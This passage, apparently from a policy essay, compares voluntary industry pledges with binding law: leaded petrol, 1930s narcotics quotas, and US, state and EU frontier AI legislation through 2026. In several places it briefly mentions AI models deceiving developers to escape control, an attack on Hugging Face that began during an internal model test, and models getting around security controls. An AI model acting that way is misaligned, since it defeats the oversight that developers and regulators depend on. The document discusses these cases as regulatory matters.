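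The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the federal government clear power over fuel additives, and in 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. Ethyl challenged the order in court and lost in 1976. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in petrol fell by about half and the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent. The two declines tracked each other closely, though petrol did not account for all of the fall in blood lead. The final ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996, 70 years after the committee's report.

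No binding federal limit was ready in 1926, so it is hard to say that the voluntary limit delayed one by half a century. The federal government had no general power over fuels, and Cumming thought regulation was a matter for the states. If officials had written a legal limit then, they would probably have chosen the same three cubic centimetres, since their own committee had found no harm. The committee's report also reassured people at least as much as the industry's promises did.

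A ban was possible, however. Switzerland prohibited leaded petrol from 1925 until 1947. Without the 1926 settlement, some American cities and states might have kept their bans, and refiners would have had more reason to develop other ways to prevent knocking, such as adding alcohol.

The larger loss was probably the independent research. In 1943 two Boston doctors, Randolph Byers and Elizabeth Lord, reported that children who had seemed to recover from lead poisoning often had lasting problems at school. The children had swallowed lead from paint and other sources, but a public research programme might have connected the finding to exhaust fumes. Binding limits might then have come in the 1950s instead of the 1970s. That is a guess, because the car and oil industries would have fought such limits with or without a voluntary standard.

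### Narcotics and public limits

Drug companies in the 1920s made far more morphine, heroin and cocaine than doctors needed, and smugglers bought much of the surplus. A 1925 international convention required governments to control the trade and send statistics to a new board in Geneva, but it did not limit how much companies could make.

As pressure for a limit grew, the leading manufacturers, mostly European, offered to divide the world's legal market among themselves by quota. They already had cartel agreements, and the plan would have benefited them by reducing total output, probably raising prices, and leaving newcomers no share. It could also have benefited the public, because a few companies with fixed quotas would have been fairly easy to monitor. Governments of manufacturing countries discussed quotas in London in 1930, and a draft based on quotas went to a conference in Geneva the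 following year.

Countries that imported their medicines objected that they would be at the mercy of a cartel with legal protection. Countries that wanted to start making drugs did not want to be shut out. The convention that governments signed in July 1931 therefore kept the idea of a limit but took the decision away from the manufacturers:

1. Each government estimates how much of each drug its country will need for medicine and science in the coming year.
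2. An international supervisory body examines the estimates and makes its own for any country that doesn't send one.
3. A country may make or import only enough to meet its estimate, its export orders and its permitted stocks.
4. If a country's imports exceed its estimate, the board in Geneva informs the other governments, which must stop exporting to it for the rest of the year.

Manufacturers could still compete for orders but could not increase the total. A company that lost business to a rival had no claim to compensation, and a new factory could open without the established companies' consent.

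The convention came into force in 1933, and within a few years licensed factories were no longer the smugglers' main source of supply. The convention was only partly responsible for this change. Legal heroin production had already fallen steeply by 1931, as governments tightened their licences under the earlier convention. Some of the illegal trade also moved to secret laboratories, which quotas and estimates could not control.

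The manufacturers' offer does not seem to have delayed the public limit, and it may have helped by making it hard to claim that a cap on production was unworkable. Governments were also in a stronger position than they had been on cartels in 1927, because they licensed the factories, received regular statistics and could compare production with medical need without relying on the companies' word. Importing countries had a direct interest in rejecting the manufacturers' terms and could vote at the conference.

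If the manufacturers had offered nothing, governments would probably still have agreed on some limit in the early 1930s, because the League's Assembly had already asked for one in 1929. It is harder to say what would have happened if governments had accepted the quotas. Factories in Turkey, outside the manufacturers' group, were already supplying smugglers on a large scale, and higher prices under the quotas would have given them a reason to produce more. Governments might then have had to replace the quotas with public limits after a delay of several years.

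## AI pledges and the making of AI law, 2023 to 2026

On 30 October 2023, three months after the first White House commitments, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that partly turned one of them, the companies' promise to test their models, into a duty. The order required anyone using more than 10²⁶ computing operations in total to train a model to inform the government and hand over the results of safety tests, but it did not require the model to pass them. No publicly known model had reached that threshold, so the requirement mainly concerned future models.

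Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The promises that Biden's White House had called a "bridge to government action" therefore outlasted the order. Trump could revoke an executive order without Congress. He could not have repealed a statute that way, but Congress had passed none on frontier safety.

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed-door forums on AI at which technology executives had unusual access to senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, recall that bills on election deception, high-risk AI and personal data then failed despite support from both parties. They think the secrecy contributed, because the press and the public had little chance to learn why rules were needed. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away. The companies' pledges may also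 have made legislation seem less urgent, though neither explanation involves them.

### Federal preemption, from a ban to a floor

State legislatures began to write the rules that Congress had not, and in 2025 federal politicians tried to stop them. That May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December Trump, who could not cancel state AI laws himself, ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge them in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes the office of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, as saying that "only Congress can establish a national framework that preempts state laws".

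The ten-year ban included no federal safety rules in return. If it had become law, developers' safety frameworks would have stayed voluntary throughout the country.

Later proposals did offer something in exchange for preempting state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have put binding duties on the largest developers. For three years, it would also have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). States could still have regulated how people used the models. Two software and technology trade groups supported the draft, while consumer groups and the main American union federation criticised the preemption.

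Supporters of preemption argue that developers should not have to follow fifty sets of rules for one model. The argument is fair when applied to forms and deadlines, but weaker when state laws closely resemble each other, as California's and New York's frontier safety laws do.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, narrowed the preemption of state law to risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed keeping any state law that was more protective than the federal one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by 4 December none of the three leading bills in Congress would have preempted stronger state laws. Within about 18 months, the debate had moved from banning state rules to treating federal rules as a minimum.

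### A voluntary framework that the public can't read

The Trump administration meanwhile worked out the details of the voluntary pre-release reviews that Trump had ordered in June 2026. In July, officials sent the leading developers a draft for comment, according to a news report cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On 4 August, the companies at a White House meeting agreed to the resulting terms, which the administration did not plan to publish.

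Some of the framework's terms are known from people who saw them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that a developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, and the tests behind that decision may be classified. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

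Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, because a developer could train its model to pass them. But which models the framework covers and what developers must do are also secret, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has broken the agreement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

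Thierer may be right that review was less voluntary than it looked. The administration had recently imposed export controls on two Anthropic models and lifted them only around the end of June. A developer that had seen this might hesitate to refuse a review.

### The accord and the blocked bill

On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure in which a single objection stops a bill. Ted Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026), and the Senate soon left Washington until after the November election.

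The coincidence is weak evidence that the accord blocked the bill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported early that morning that negotiations between the parties had already stalled. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and the next day Trump had dismissed the industry's calls for regulation.

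Another bill had failed in the same way on 16 September. Republican John Kennedy wanted advanced models to have a "kill switch" that their developers could use in an emergency. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that the requirement might cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the danger first. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) does not report Paul mentioning the companies' promises. The accord could still have helped opponents of regulation afterwards by giving them an alternative to point to.

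### How a promise becomes a duty

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to do much of what they had promised at Seoul, including publishing a safety framework and following it. New York's RAISE Act is similar, and the European Union's AI Act covers many of the same practices through its code of practice. The table gives the main terms.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
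|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| Developers with the most duties | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Those whose models pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
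| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to have an independent audit of their compliance every year, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The other two state laws have no such requirement. The Illinois rule is much closer to the White House accord's promise of an outside auditor, but it is legally binding.

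Under SB 53, the state attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that does not follow its own framework. This provides outside enforcement, which a company's own policy lacks. But the developer still writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic publishes a separate document for complying with SB 53, so California may not be able to enforce the more ambitious parts of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

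An early dispute concerned the wording of a developer's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also act on its own for long periods. Before 2026 this would have been an argument about company policy, but now a court could decide it. Neither California nor the European Commission seems to have fined a frontier developer under these laws by early December.

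The definition of an incident leaves another gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws mostly require actual harm, such as death, injury or lost property, before an event counts as a critical safety incident. The laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape control. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a developer could argue that it need not report a similar one. The federal draft of June 2026 dropped the requirement of actual harm.

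Lawmakers sometimes sought stricter requirements, which were then weakened in negotiations with companies and governors. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after securing changes that brought it much closer to California's law.

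In Europe, by contrast, an attempt to keep the rules for general-purpose AI models voluntary failed. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. The European Parliament resisted, and the final AI Act made the main duties binding.

### What a maximum fine is worth

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $127,000 a minute. At that rate, it would earn enough to pay California's maximum fine for one violation in about eight minutes, and New York's $3 million fine in 24 minutes. A hundred separate violations in California would cost about 13 hours' revenue. A European fine of 3 percent of yearly revenue equals 11 days' revenue for Anthropic or any other company large enough for the percentage to apply.

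These figures compare fines with revenue rather than profit, so they understate how much a fine hurts. The American fines may also be enough to enforce duties that are easy to meet, such as publishing a document, since a company gains little by refusing. They are much less likely to make a company delay a valuable model. If its own framework required a month of extra safeguards before release, the company could gain more by breaking the framework and paying $1 million.

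### What the developers asked for

In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and shutdown controls for the largest models and let the state sue over serious harm. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. Anthropic sought amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out large models without considering how people used them.

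A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have let a voluntary signature replace a legal duty. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

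OpenAI took a different position on 9 September 2026, when it asked Congress for mandatory national rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists its requests, which included:

- common protocols for tests and independent assessments
- clear rules for reporting incidents
- prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls
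- tests for misaligned behaviour that a developer must complete before releasing a model.

OpenAI, which had already pushed to toughen SB 53, also backed four California bills. It called its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states create a baseline that Congress can later adopt for the whole country.

Critics suspect that large companies ask for rules they already meet. If a law required an annual audit costing $10 million (an invented figure), the audit would take about 0.015 percent of yearly revenue at a company with $67 billion, but 10 percent at one with $100 million. The larger company could welcome the law because smaller rivals would find it harder to compete.

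Supporters answer that a well-drafted law can exempt small companies. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a developer had to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit only if it had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. A company that spends that much can afford an audit. Rules that the leaders already meet can also be useful, because they bind careless competitors and stop the leaders from lowering their standards later.

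A law may also require tests that nobody knows how to run. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the most important requirements in an earlier OpenAI proposal for federal rules depend on methods that do not yet exist. Until officials or independent experts develop those methods, the companies would strongly influence what the law means in practice.

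On 16 October, Politico published a leaked copy of an AI bill drafted by Anthropic. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the bill would have required outside evaluations but let evaluators certify themselves. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to stop a dangerous model, and the court would have had to consider the harm to the developer. The bill would also have preempted the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

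Court review protects companies from officials who misuse their power, which Anthropic had recently had reason to worry about. The draft was also stronger than FRONTIER on security and models that escape containment. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the language on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

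Six weeks later Dario Amodei proposed much tougher legislation. He wanted independent tests backed by government authority to block unsafe models, evaluators inside the companies, and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he still rejected a full pause, while Congressman Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Apparently, either critics of the leaked draft had changed Anthropic's public position or the company had wanted more than the draft contained.

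### Congress in December 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November election. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice.

Three bills on frontier AI safety were then before Congress or in draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

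| Bill | Who tests the models | What a developer needs for release | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | To meet safety standards set by the government | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval for each advanced model | Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard, though the government could block a model | Lori Trahan, a Democrat, without her original Republican partner |

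SAFE AI would also let a federal testing centre limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Such a limit would legally oblige developers to slow down, whereas agreeing among themselves to do so might break antitrust law. Sara Jacobs, one of SAFE AI's sponsors, presented it as the opposite of self-regulation, saying "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

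Most of SAFE AI would take effect 18 months after passage, but the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most of its duties would begin in September 2028. Until then, the country would still depend on state laws and on promises such as the accord.

Lieu wanted Congress to pass a narrower bill before the new members took their seats in January. His AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The maximum penalty is about a ninth of what Anthropic earned per day in the third quarter. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured tests, so it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began during an internal test of an unreleased model.

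Passing any of these bills would take Republican votes. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. If every member voted and all Democrats agreed, that would take 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers had not agreed on the core of a final bill.

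### Forestalling or preparation

Trump's use of the accord in place of new rules fits forestalling best. OpenAI's 2025 request that California accept a voluntary agreement in place of state rules also fits. The blocked Senate bills are weaker evidence, since the negotiations had stalled before the companies signed the accord. Paul also gave other reasons for his objection, though these may not have been his real reasons.

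The laws in California, New York and Europe are consistent with the view that voluntary pledges prepare the way for binding rules, since they made the safety framework, a practice developers had invented, a legal duty. Some proposals in Congress are linked even more directly to statements from the industry. On 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called such evaluators one of the most promising suggestions and wanted to require them at every company. The SAFE AI bill would place government evaluators at the companies. Another bill, on monitoring AI that improves itself, responds to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

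The same voluntary promise can support arguments for and against binding rules. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups acknowledged the companies' progress on voluntary transparency but cited its limits to argue for binding standards (ARI, 2026). Two weeks later, Trump argued that little more was needed because the companies were willing to police themselves.

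Timing can't show which effect was stronger. The break-ins of 2026 gave companies a reason to promise more and legislators a reason to write bills, so both promises and bills would have increased even if neither had influenced the other. A delay in legislation after a pledge also proves little, because Congress often fails to pass laws on subjects where no industry has promised anything.

Comparing governments is a little more informative. Many of the same companies made the same promises at Seoul to an audience that included policymakers in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington. The European Union kept the binding duties it had just adopted, California added its own within 16 months, and Congress had passed nothing comparable by early December 2026. The promises alone can't explain the different results. The White House pledges may have had more effect in Washington, where the companies made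 them, but Congress was also divided, and the president who took office in 2025 opposed new limits.
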